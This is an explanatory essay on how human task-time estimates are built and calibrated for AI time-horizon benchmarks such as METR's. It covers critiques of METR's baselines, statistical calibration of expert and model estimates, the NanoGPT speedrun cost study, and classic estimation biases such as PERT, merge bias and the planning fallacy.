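Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, is the most thorough hostile critique of the method. Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects to the artificial tasks and to what he calls an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people, drawn from METR's peers.

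Much of the criticism of METR's tasks comes from METR's own list of their limitations. A computer scores every task, so the tasks seldom require judging what counts as a good result, as real projects do. The AI doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone else. Few tasks involve using a scarce resource efficiently, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Witkin credits METR for disclosing these limitations but thinks its readers have ignored them.

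In the January note, Kwa goes further than Witkin on one point, arguing that METR would find it hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overstate performance on real work. AI companies can turn almost any automatically scored task into training material, and they train heavily on such tasks, so METR would have to make more realistic tasks than the companies do.

Kwa and colleagues at METR scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. At a given length, AI systems did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This is some evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems. However, even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports far shorter horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

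Witkin's complaint about the baseliners is harder to answer. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa concedes that each task with baselines has only a few. Kwa responds that when METR added random errors to the times in a sensitivity analysis, the results barely changed. A consistent bias wouldn't affect the trend either. If every baseliner takes 50% longer than the right reference person would, every horizon is 50% too long, but the doubling time is unchanged.

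A bias that grows with task length is more serious, and its effect on the doubling time depends on the period measured. Kwa argues that even this bias wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. From GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the time horizon doubled about 14 times. If METR's times are accurate for short tasks but twice too long for the longest, one of those doublings is spurious, and the true doubling time is only about 7% longer than the measured one. But OpenAI's o1 had already reached 40 minutes in December 2024, about four doublings below Opus 4.6. If the spurious doubling came after o1, the true doubling time for that period is nearly a third longer. METR's Tom Cunningham similarly noted that errors in the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

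ErnestScribbler pointed out that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would be wrong. Testing for this bias requires data on who attempted each task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

Kwa's defence works better for a forecaster than for a regulator. He stands most firmly by the long-run rate of improvement, and Witkin goes too far in dismissing it, since a two- or threefold error in the human times is small compared with the growth in time horizons from seconds to hours. But a capability threshold depends on the horizon of one particular model, which Kwa never claimed to know precisely. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half. If a law had set its threshold at five hours, METR could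 not have said whether that model had crossed it.

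## Turning untimed expert estimates into reference points

METR has no timed baselines for many of its longest tasks, so someone has to estimate how long each would take a human. OpenAI's hour ratings for its research tasks are also estimates. An untimed estimate can still be useful to someone who knows how far off such estimates tend to be.

### Why some tasks have no baseline

The most obvious reason to estimate task times instead of measuring them is cost. METR (2026) puts the wage of a junior AI researcher at $150 an hour, so one attempt at a month-long task of 167 hours costs about $25,000. Kwa and colleagues report that the baseliners' success rate was often below 50% on longer tasks. Getting three successful times for one month-long task could therefore take six attempts and cost $150,000, if failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

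The length of the tasks is itself a problem, because AI systems improve while people are being timed. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons grow by about a fifth each month. A suite that needs several rounds of month-long human attempts may be too easy for AI systems by the time its human times are ready.

For some tasks, METR did find people to try, but none succeeded. Kwa and colleagues still checked that each task in their suite could be completed by at least one person. Many of those people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so their times don't count as baselines.

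In these cases a METR researcher estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert or looking at the times of similar tasks.

### What people use instead

A task's author knows the solution and can easily forget the dead ends a newcomer would explore. Reviewers who come to the task fresh avoid some of this, but they can miss a difficulty that only shows up when someone does the work. In a quality check, someone does the work, but their time can be too short if they already know the answer, or too long if they stop to write down a fault in the instructions.

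Another option is to use times that were collected for a different purpose. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* does this for several benchmarks. For the original OSWorld, a test of computer use, the human times are the lengths of recorded demonstrations. People succeeded on only 72% of OSWorld's tasks, so METR divides each length by 0.72, which makes it about 39% longer. METR reasons that someone who succeeds about three times in four needs four attempts for every three successes.

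The same correction, dividing the time by the chance of success, can be very large when success is unlikely. For questions in the style of the AIME, an American school maths contest, METR's Thomas Kwa relied partly on having sat the exam four times. The exam allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, and Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the question times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, they range from about 5 to 24 minutes. Kwa put a strong contestant's chance of success at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last. Dividing 24 minutes by 0.10 gives four hours. That is only right if each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, but a contestant who doesn't know the mathematics won't solve the question by trying again.

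Security contests are a third source of borrowed times. Teams compete to break into deliberately vulnerable programs, and the organisers record when the first team solves each challenge. This first-solve time is a real measurement, but only of the fastest team. If 100 teams attempt a challenge, and their times are log-normal and typically differ from the median by a factor of two, the winner needs on average less than a fifth of the median time. The first-solve time also falls as more teams enter, even when the challenge stays the same. It may include hours that the winners spent on other challenges, and it records an hour of work by five people as one hour.

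People who have done a piece of work can estimate how long it took. They remember the failed ideas, which an outsider can't see in the finished product, but few of them kept track of their hours. Getting estimates from language models is much cheaper than getting them from people, and a model can rate thousands of tasks in a day, which makes its estimates tempting to use but hard to check.

### From a bracket to a number

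Many datasets have time brackets instead of times. SWE-bench Verified sorts its software repairs into four, based on ratings that OpenAI collected from annotators.

A time horizon calculation needs one number per task, so Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of each bracket's two ends. The second bracket runs from 15 to 60 minutes, which gives √(15 × 60), or 30 minutes. They also timed their own contractors on six of the tasks.

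| Annotators' bracket | Ends (minutes) | Value assigned | Contractors' average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | about 1 and 15 | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (four tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 15 and 60 | 30 minutes | not timed |
| 1 to 4 hours | 60 and 240 | 2 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes (two tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | 240 and 960 | 8 hours | not timed |

The top bracket has no upper end, so Kwa and colleagues assumed a limit of 16 hours. A limit of 8 hours would have put the hardest tasks at 5.7 hours, and a limit of 40 would have put them at 12.6. The choice hardly mattered here because only three tasks were in the bracket. In a suite meant to test month-long work, most tasks would fall in the top bracket, and the assumed limit would largely determine the result.

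The problem was in the bottom bracket, which was assigned a value of 3.9 minutes. That value implies a lower limit of about one minute, since a lower limit of zero would make the geometric mean zero. But contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for the four tasks they tried, so three of the four took longer than the bracket's upper limit. The geometric mean of those times is more than eight times the assigned value, and slightly above the value assigned to the next bracket up.

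Kwa and colleagues think these low values for easy repairs help explain why time horizons doubled every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 207 days on the main suite. Part of the difference also comes from the periods covered, because the main trend starts in 2019 and SWE-bench Verified had results for only six models, from late 2023 onwards.

The low values affected the weaker models most. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o1, from the end of that year, had horizons of 39 minutes and 51 minutes. The horizon grew about sixfold between the two models on METR's tasks and more than sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified.

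The annotators' estimates may have been sound for the engineer they had in mind, who already knew the code, but the contractors didn't know it. If a newcomer needs half an hour to get oriented, a 4-minute repair takes 34 minutes and a two-hour repair takes two and a half hours, which is close to the contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Annotators therefore need to know whether to count that time.

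### How far estimates miss

Some of METR's tasks have both an estimate and a later successful timed attempt. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR used these tasks to measure how far off its estimates usually are, and found that 80% fell within a factor of four of the task's "true" length, meaning the length that many baselines would converge on. A ten-hour estimate would therefore usually mean a true length between two and a half and forty hours.

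A single timed attempt isn't much more accurate than an estimate, because people differ so much in speed. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of about three of the true length. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation was 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single attempts. Weighting each by one over the square of its standard deviation, as statisticians usually do, gives an estimate a little more than half the weight of a timed attempt. The geometric mean of three attempts has a standard deviation of 0.45 and would usually be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length.

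Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed METR's data, cites a METR researcher as saying that only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. This figure is less favourable, but the two results may be compatible because a single measured time is itself noisy. Combining that noise with the error in the estimates gives a standard deviation of about 1.31, at which 60% of estimates would be within a factor of three of one person's time. Korenblit also found that people's times on the same task include more extreme values than a log-normal curve would produce, so intervals that assume such a curve will miss more often than they should.

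METR's figures come only from tasks that baseliners managed to finish, and nobody has checked METR's estimates for the month-long tasks in the same way. The figures therefore don't show that estimates are nearly as good as timing people on every task. Estimators can also all err in the same direction. The nuclear staff who expected a set of actions to take 30 minutes needed nearly 90, and averaging several colleagues' guesses would probably not have helped.

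### Calibrating the estimates

Calibration uses tasks that have both an estimate and a measured time to correct the tasks that have only an estimate. The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log(measured time) = a + b × log(estimate)

With natural logarithms, the correction for an untimed task is then:

corrected time = e^a × estimate^b

The constant a corrects an error that is proportionally the same for tasks of every length. For example, if people always guess half the true time, e^a is 2 and b is 1. The slope b corrects an error whose proportion changes with task length. A slope below 1 means that estimators exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks, as the SWE-bench annotators seem to have done when judged against the contractors.

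Suppose five tasks have both times.

| Task | Estimate | Measured time | Time predicted by the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2.0 hours |
| B | 2 hours | 2 hours | 3.5 hours |
| C | 4 hours | 16 hours | 6.1 hours |
| D | 8 hours | 8 hours | 10.6 hours |
| E | 16 hours | 16 hours | 18.4 hours |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.8, and e^a is 2, so the corrected time is 2 × estimate^0.8. An untimed task estimated at 10 hours gets a corrected time of 12.6 hours.

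The corrected time needs an interval because the measured times scatter around the line. Task C took 2.6 times as long as the line predicts, and task B about 0.6 times as long. To measure the scatter, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of each task's ratio, squares the logarithms, adds them, divides by three (five tasks minus the two fitted numbers) and takes the square root, which gives 0.67. If the line were exactly right, 80% of measured times would be within a factor of 2.4 of it. The line is itself uncertain because it is fitted to only five tasks, and allowing for that widens the factor to 3.6. The 80% interval for the ten-hour task therefore runs from about 3.5 to 46 hours.

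For an estimate of 100 hours, far beyond the longest task in the table, the line gives 80 hours, with an interval from 11 to nearly 600 hours. A simpler correction multiplies every estimate by the average error, about 1.5, and gives 152 hours. Five tasks are too few to show which correction is better, because the slope has a standard error of 0.3 and could easily be 1, as the simpler correction assumes. The choice of correction therefore changes the result by almost a factor of two for tasks of this length, where a regulator would most want to know the answer.

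The analyst has to fit a line that predicts measured times from estimates, rather than the reverse. When estimates are noisy, some of the longest ones are long only because someone guessed too high, and a line fitted in this direction adjusts them downward. METR thinks the estimates for most of the longest tasks in its suite are probably too high for this reason.

Selection biases the estimates in the opposite direction, because every task with a measured time was finished by somebody, while the untimed tasks include some that nobody who tried could finish. A line fitted to the timed tasks may therefore underestimate how long the untimed tasks take. One remedy is to time a few randomly chosen tasks from the untimed group, whatever the cost. Even two or three would show whether the line fits them too.

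An evaluator can carry the intervals into the time horizon by recalculating it many times, each time drawing a new length for every task from its interval. But this adds more error to lengths that already contain some, so it shows how wide the uncertainty is without removing the bias. In its March note, METR added errors of known size to the task lengths, recorded how much the time horizon moved, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon that error-free lengths would give. This produced the suggested cut of about 30% in the best models' horizons. The extrapolation goes beyond any data, and METR warns against putting much weight on the result.

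### Asking several experts

Suppose three experts estimate that an untimed task takes 20, 40 and 80 hours. The geometric mean, which weights them equally, is 40 hours. An organiser can improve on this estimate by first asking all three about tasks with known times, then giving more weight to the experts whose answers were closest. Risk analysts have used versions of this method for decades. Some also score whether each expert's stated ranges contain the right answer as often as they should, so that experts don't gain weight just by sounding confident.

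If the first expert's errors on the known tasks have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the others' have 1.0, weighting each expert by one over the square of that figure gives the first expert four times the weight of each colleague. The pooled estimate then falls from 40 hours to 28. This method needs a fair number of known tasks. With only three or four, a mediocre expert can easily beat a good one by luck, so equal weights are safer.

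Pooling estimates reduces only the errors that experts don't share. By METR's figures, one expert's estimate is usually within a factor of four. The pooled estimate of three experts with independent errors would usually be within a factor of 2.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained in the same place or read the same description of the task, that factor rises to about 3. Collecting private estimates before any discussion, as the NRC did with its fire panel, at least lets the organiser see how far apart the experts were.

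### Using a failed attempt

An analyst can also combine an expert's estimate with a failed attempt, such as one in which someone worked for 12 hours without finishing.

Suppose an expert estimates that a task takes 10 hours, and someone who attempts it gives up after 12. Assuming the estimate has the error that METR found for estimates, the analyst weights each possible task length by the chance that someone would still not have finished after 12 hours. With METR's spread for individual attempts, that chance is about 13% if the task's true length is 5 hours and 88% if it is 30. This weighting raises the best estimate from 10 hours to about 21. If the person had given up after two hours, it would rise only to about 12, because most people would not finish a ten-hour task in two hours anyway.

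This answers part of METR's case for excluding failed attempts, since someone who leaves early for better-paid work barely changes the estimate. People without the right expertise are a bigger problem. If a web developer spends 12 hours failing to repair a program for graphics processors, that reveals little about how long a specialist would need, and counting the attempt would make the estimate much too long. So the analyst still has to decide whose time they are estimating.

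### Sixteen hours for one per cent

METR faced most of these difficulties in July 2026, when it tried to estimate the cost of human research. It wanted to find an AI agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human researcher starts to achieve more than the agent for the same money. It chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, but nobody had logged the hours people worked to set them.

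METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They estimated that each record took between 5 and 40 hours of work. The total was 142 hours for a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. Much of the time went into ideas that failed. One record took 25 hours, including about 20 hours of exploring before the contributor found the idea that worked.

METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the work behind each record from the code changes, the contributors' discussion and the timing logs. METR asked it how long a single experienced engineer would need, warned it against hindsight, and gave it examples ranging from half an hour for changing one setting to 35 hours or more for an original invention. For records since January 2025, the model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours for each 1%.

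METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at its assumed wage. The model's original estimate was 10 hours. On the six records from the interviews, its total was about 37% lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58 to make the two totals match. The news site The Decoder reported that both approaches had arrived at about 16 hours, and METR's own summary gives the same impression, but the model's figure reached 16 only after this adjustment.

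The two methods therefore agree mostly because the correction forces them to match on the six records. Their agreement tests only whether those six were typical. The model's uncorrected estimates suggest they were, at about 9 hours per 1% gain for the six and 10 overall. That supports applying the interview figure to other records, but it doesn't show that the figure is right, because a contributor who remembered twice the true hours would have doubled both answers. The correction factor is also imprecise because it rests on only six records. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so a 1% gain could take between 11 and 26 hours.

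The model's estimates also did not track the contributors' answers closely across records. The model estimated about 7 hours for the record that took 40, which involved a lot of reading and experimenting before a fairly small change. METR got similar results when it rated whole contributions and their parts separately, but that shows only that the model is consistent.

Both methods leave out some of the work. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and conversation over the year, which METR did not count. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the two contributors reported on average. The estimate also excludes the research papers behind some of the ideas and work by people who never set a record. METR accepts that 16 hours is probably too low.

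The errors affect the AI results unevenly. At $2,500 for each 1%, Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300. At $10,000 the horizon would be $14,400, and at $1,000 it would be only $120. METR says the ranking of models is roughly stable, but GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 at the lowest price.

### What a model's estimate refers to

The NanoGPT prompt specified an experienced engineer working alone. Without such an instruction, it is unclear whose time a language model is estimating. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this in 4,100 separate sessions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, asking how long a task would take a skilled human professional, a frontier AI agent, or "you".

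Fable's estimates for a human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Small wording changes had much less effect. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by around 10%, and replacing "a professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. The gap between human and AI estimates also grew with task length. On short tasks, the models' estimates for themselves were no shorter than those for a person, but on long tasks they were about a tenth as long.

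On a few tasks that involved rebuilding an existing program, the models also named the program's original author as the "skilled human professional". For LuaJIT, a fast engine for running programs in the Lua language, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human, which is two years of full-time work. Sol's human estimate was almost the same. Two years may be reasonable for inventing LuaJIT, but someone rebuilding it would have the finished program to copy from. A regulator who based a threshold on the human estimate would credit an AI system with two years of work for a much shorter job. Comparing the two models' estimates wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both models could have learned the program's history from the same web pages.

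No one timed people on these tasks, so the experiment shows how much the answers depend on the question but not which answer is correct. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could, however, check the models' forecasts of their own working time. They asked Fable 5.1, Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra to forecast how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, then had each model do the tasks in a separate session with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median time taken was 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol.

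Calibration would fix much of Sol's error, because Sol overestimated fairly consistently, by a factor of about three, on both short and long tasks. It could not much improve the forecasts of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two older models that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tried first, on tasks that involved rebuilding programs. Both models tended to predict about an hour and a half whatever the task. Opus looked well calibrated, with an average forecast of 99 minutes against an average runtime of 85, only because its runs happened to average close to its usual guess. GPT-5.5 gave similar forecasts but took 17.5 minutes on average. An evaluator who checked only Opus's averages would have missed that its forecasts barely distinguished a ten-minute task from a three-hour one.

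## Estimates built from steps and subtasks, and when they mislead

Someone who can't judge a month-long task as a whole can still divide it into parts, estimate the time for each and add them up. The careful driver's 1.15 seconds and the nuclear operator standard are both structural estimates of this kind. The method works well for practised, routine work that goes right the first time. On other work it can be wrong by a factor of two or more, usually because the listed parts differ from what people actually do.

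### Motions and keystrokes

Factory engineers have calculated times for manual jobs since the 1940s. The best-known system of predetermined motion times is Methods-Time Measurement. An analyst breaks a job into small movements such as reaching, grasping and positioning, looks up a standard time for each, and adds the times together. The times are in units of 0.036 seconds, so a job that adds up to 500 units should take a trained worker 18 seconds, before any allowance for rest.

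*The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) adds up the times of individual steps to predict how long an expert takes to do a known computer task without mistakes. In the paper's own tests, the model's predictions for short tasks were typically off by about 21%.

Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends 0.28 seconds for a keystroke, 1.1 for pointing with the mouse, 0.1 for pressing or releasing its button, and 1.2 for a pause to think. To delete a file on an early Macintosh, the user points at the file, presses the button, drags the file to the trash, releases the button and points back at the window. Those actions take 3.5 seconds. An experienced user also pauses twice, to decide on the deletion and to find the file, which makes 5.9 seconds. A new user checks the result of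 every step and pauses seven times, which makes 11.9. (Kieras prints 12.6, but the listed times don't add up to that.)

All three totals involve the same hand movements, so the estimate depends mostly on how many pauses the analyst assumes. Kieras calls deciding this the hardest part of the method. The 1.2 seconds also covers routine thinking, such as remembering a filename, but not problem-solving. Most tasks that evaluators set for frontier AI consist largely of problem-solving.

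Adding up step times works for routine jobs because independent errors partly cancel. If a job has 25 equally long steps and each step's standard time is typically off by 20%, the total is typically off by 4%. An error that affects every step doesn't cancel, so an analyst who uses an expert's times for a newcomer will be off by as large a percentage on the total as on each step.

### Project networks

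In the late 1950s the US Navy developed the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which it used to manage the Polaris missile project. A planner draws a network showing which activities have to wait for others, and asks an expert for three times for each activity: the shortest (a), the most likely (m) and the longest (b). The usual formulas are:

average time = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

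For an activity that might take 2, 4 or 12 hours, the average is 5 hours and the standard deviation is about 1.7 hours. The planner then adds the averages along each path through the network and takes the largest total as the length of the project.

In *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, Baker and Trietsch (2019) explain that PERT's developers chose these formulas quite arbitrarily, and that real times are likely to vary more than the second one implies. The original 1959 paper recorded doubts that experts could give unbiased times, and recommended calibrating them. Baker and Trietsch know of nobody who followed that advice. They prefer to model times as log-normal, which they say fits field data better.

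According to the Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis*, PERT is a good approximation when a project has a single path, with each activity following the last. Even then, the time estimates have to allow for steps that go wrong.

### Steps that fail

Suppose a task has ten steps of 10 minutes each, and each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time. Adding up the steps gives 100 minutes. If a failure only means repeating the step, each step takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, and the task takes an average of about 111 minutes. If any failure sends the person back to the beginning, the average rises to about 187 minutes, because the chance of ten successes in a row is 35%.

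For n steps of length t, each with a chance p of success, the expected times are:

repeat the step: n × t / p

restart the task: t × (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

A mistake can also go unnoticed until a final test. In that case every attempt takes the full 100 minutes, and the expected time is 100 divided by 0.35, or 287 minutes.

| Expected time in minutes | 10 steps, 90% success | 20 steps, 90% success | 10 steps, 80% success |
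|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Repeat the failed step | 111 | 222 | 125 |
| Restart at once | 187 | 723 | 416 |
| Restart after a final test | 287 | 1,645 | 931 |

Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the time if each failure means an immediate restart. If the work is saved halfway through a ten-step task, and a failure means restarting only from the last saved point, the expected time falls from 187 minutes to 139. An estimator therefore needs to know how often steps fail, how much work a failure destroys, and how soon someone would notice it.

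The calculation treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed. People usually learn from a mistake, which makes the second attempt quicker and more likely to succeed, but a failure may also show that the whole approach was wrong. PERT cannot represent going back to an earlier step. Baker and Trietsch describe an extension called GERT, in which the network is random and work can loop back with a given probability. They consider it a practical improvement because such networks are common in real projects.

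### Adding skewed times

Even if every step succeeds, adding the typical times of the parts doesn't give the typical time of the whole. Suppose a task has three subtasks, each with a log-normal time whose median is one hour and whose standard deviation is 1 in natural logarithms, which is close to the error METR found in its untimed estimates. Each subtask takes e^(1/2), or 1.65, hours on average, so the expected total is about 5 hours, although the medians add up to 3. A person would finish within 3 hours only about a third of the time.

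With three subtasks, there is a good chance that at least one will be slow enough to outweigh any time saved on the others. The effect is much smaller when times vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected total is 3.4 hours.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, call this mistake the summation fallacy and found that it could bias professionals' time predictions. Only expected values can safely be added. If the experts in the example gave the most likely time for each subtask, they would say 22 minutes each time, and the total would be 66 minutes for a job that takes 5 hours on average.

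PERT's formula corrects only part of this error, because experts asked for the shortest and longest times rarely think of the real extremes. If their shortest time is one that only one attempt in twenty would beat, and their longest is one that only one in twenty would exceed, the formula gives an average of 1.14 hours per subtask and a total of 3.4 hours.

Adding the upper limits causes the opposite error. Each subtask has a 90% chance of taking less than 3.6 hours, and those limits add up to 10.8 hours. But the three subtasks are unlikely to all run long, so the whole task has a 90% chance of taking less than roughly 9 hours. Slides from the research laboratory Simula show the same mistake in a software plan, which adds activity ranges of 15–25, 40–80 and 45–55 hours to get a total of 100–160 hours. If those were symmetrical 90% ranges for independent activities, the 90% range for the total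 would be about 109–151 hours. According to the slides, people's original ranges are also usually too narrow, so the two errors may partly offset each other, though planners shouldn't rely on this.

The right total depends on what the estimate is for. For a budget, it is the expected time of 5 hours. The geometric mean, which METR uses, is about 4 hours.

### Parallel branches

When two branches of a project run in parallel, the project has to wait for the slower one. If the branches are independent and each has a 50% chance of finishing by hour 10, the chance that both finish by then is only 25%. With three branches, it is 12.5%.

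*Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes merge bias, in which a milestone that depends on several activities is less likely to be on time than any one of them. In its example, a building's electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a heating test with the same odds reduces it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose key delivery milestone depended on 57 activities and was already five days behind. The program had identified only one risk, with 3,920 activities still to do. Even if the 57 activities were independent and each had a 98% chance of being on time, the milestone would have had less than a one-in-three chance.

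PERT's longest-path calculation omits this effect, so it significantly underestimates average project durations, according to Ballesteros-Pérez's *M-PERT*. PMI advises against using PERT for risk analysis on any schedule with more than one parallel path. According to Baker and Trietsch, PERT's developers knew about the problem. They described the longest-path rule as a convenient approximation and said that a better method already existed.

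The size of the correction depends on how much the times vary. If each branch has a median of 10 hours and typically differs from it by a factor of 1.5, two branches have an even chance of both finishing within about 12.5 hours, and ten branches of all finishing within about 18. Shared causes of delay reduce the effect. Two branches that depend on the same supplier, for example, tend to be late together. If their times have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both finish by hour 10 rises from a quarter to a third.

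Merging affects how long a team takes, but not how many hours of work the team does. One person working alone does the two branches one after the other, so their times add up. In an emergency at a nuclear plant, where two operators may have to act at once in different places, merging can determine whether they finish in time.

### Work that can be divided

METR's time horizons refer to serial human labour, meaning work in which each part depends on what came before. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR applies the same reasoning to searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 667 hours, or four months of full-time work, but 667 readers could finish in an hour. Similarly, a developer could split the text among many copies of an AI system that couldn't carry out a four-month project.

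METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Ten strangers who each took a tenth of the job would interfere with one another's work.

Many real projects are somewhere between the two. Suppose a company wants to convert a program to another language. It needs 40 hours to design the new version, 4 hours to convert each of 100 files, and 30 hours to fit everything together. The total is 470 hours of labour, but a hundred programmers could convert the files at the same time, so the longest chain of dependent work is 40 + 4 + 30, or 74 hours. METR's rule excludes work that people could trivially split into independent pieces, but it doesn't settle how to count this project. Someone estimating how much labour an AI system could replace would use 470 hours. But 74 hours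 is a closer measure of how long a chain of dependent work the system can sustain, and saying that it "did a 470-hour task" would exaggerate that ability about sixfold.

### Search and abandoned attempts

A finished piece of research is a poor guide to how long it took, because it leaves out abandoned ideas like those in the NanoGPT speedrun. Suppose each idea takes two hours to try, and one in ten works. Someone who counts the steps in the finished research will estimate two hours, but the expected time is 20 hours, with a 12% chance of taking more than 40.

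The estimate depends almost entirely on the success rate, which is hard to know in advance. The expected time would be 10 hours if one idea in five worked, but 100 hours if only one in fifty did.

Search can be divided among several people only if the ideas they try don't build on one another. Ten people who each try a different idea have a 65% chance that at least one of them succeeds in the first two hours. METR would divide up a search that consists of trying every setting on a list, but experiments have to be done in order when each one depends on what the researcher learned from the last failure. So 20 hours of search may be one long task or ten short ones, and an estimator has to find out which.

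### Steps nobody knew about

People can only estimate times for the steps they think of. For example, Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX left out the extra alarms that pilots would have to interpret. Listing more steps doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because a detailed plan can make people more confident that nothing is missing.

Past projects show how much work a plan usually leaves out, though not what that work will be this time. If a fifth of the hours on earlier projects went on unlisted work, the listed steps made up 80% of the total. A new plan with 40 listed hours should therefore become 40 / 0.8, or 50 hours. A common mistake is to add a fifth to the plan, which gives 48 hours. The error grows with the missing share. If half the work is usually missing, the estimate should double to 80 hours, but adding half gives only 60.

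### The planning fallacy

People often expect their own projects to go as planned even though they know most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an undergraduate thesis when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third met their own prediction. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days. The average delay would have been longer with the four students who still hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later.

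Students who expected to finish later than others generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so an adviser who knew the usual delay could have corrected their predictions. In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues eliminated the bias by having people connect their predictions with their past experience.

Multiplying an expert's estimate for an AI task by 55.5/33.9, or about 1.6, would still be a mistake. The students predicted a completion date, which also depends on other courses, interruptions and procrastination. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, stress that predictions of completion dates are more prone to this bias than predictions of working time, and human-time reference points for AI mostly refer to working time. The experts also usually estimate for somebody else, and Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated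 how long other people would take.

The bias seems to grow with the length of the task. *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation* (Forsyth and Burt, 2006) reviews 35 comparisons of predicted and actual times from earlier research. People had underestimated 10 of 18 tasks shorter than an hour, 3 of 4 that took between about 2 and 17 hours, and 11 of 13 that took at least a day. The middle group is too small to say much about, and tasks that last for days leave more room for interruptions. But the pattern suggests dividing a long task into short ones might remove some of the optimism.

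### Does listing the parts help?

Unpacking means listing the parts of a task before estimating how long the whole task will take. In an experiment by Kruger and Evans (2004), people who first listed everyone they had to buy a Christmas present for predicted longer shopping times than people who made no list.

However, an estimate can depend on which parts of the task are mentioned. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas asked 152 students how many minutes they would need to format a dictionary entry on a computer. All of them could see the finished page. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes when the question mentioned no specific steps. It rose to 12.7 when the question mentioned adding special phonetic characters, which is slow work, and fell to 6.2 when it mentioned italics and bold.

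The position of a part in the sequence also mattered. Students imagining getting ready for a date estimated an average of about 74 minutes if the question mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, at the start, and about 49 minutes if it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, at the end. Mentioning parts that people would think of anyway, such as taking a shower, made no significant difference. Nobody did either task, so these experiments show how easily a list can change an estimate, but not which estimate was right.

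Estimating each part and adding the results usually gives a longer total than a single estimate of the whole, partly because people round the time for each part. If someone rounds twenty 3-minute steps up to 5 minutes each, the estimate for an hour's work becomes an hour and 40 minutes. Forsyth and Burt had 40 students plan and then carry out six short office tasks, such as proofreading and delivering letters. Each student gave separate times for three of the tasks and one combined time for the other three. Most of the estimates were round numbers and too long, and the combined ones were more accurate.

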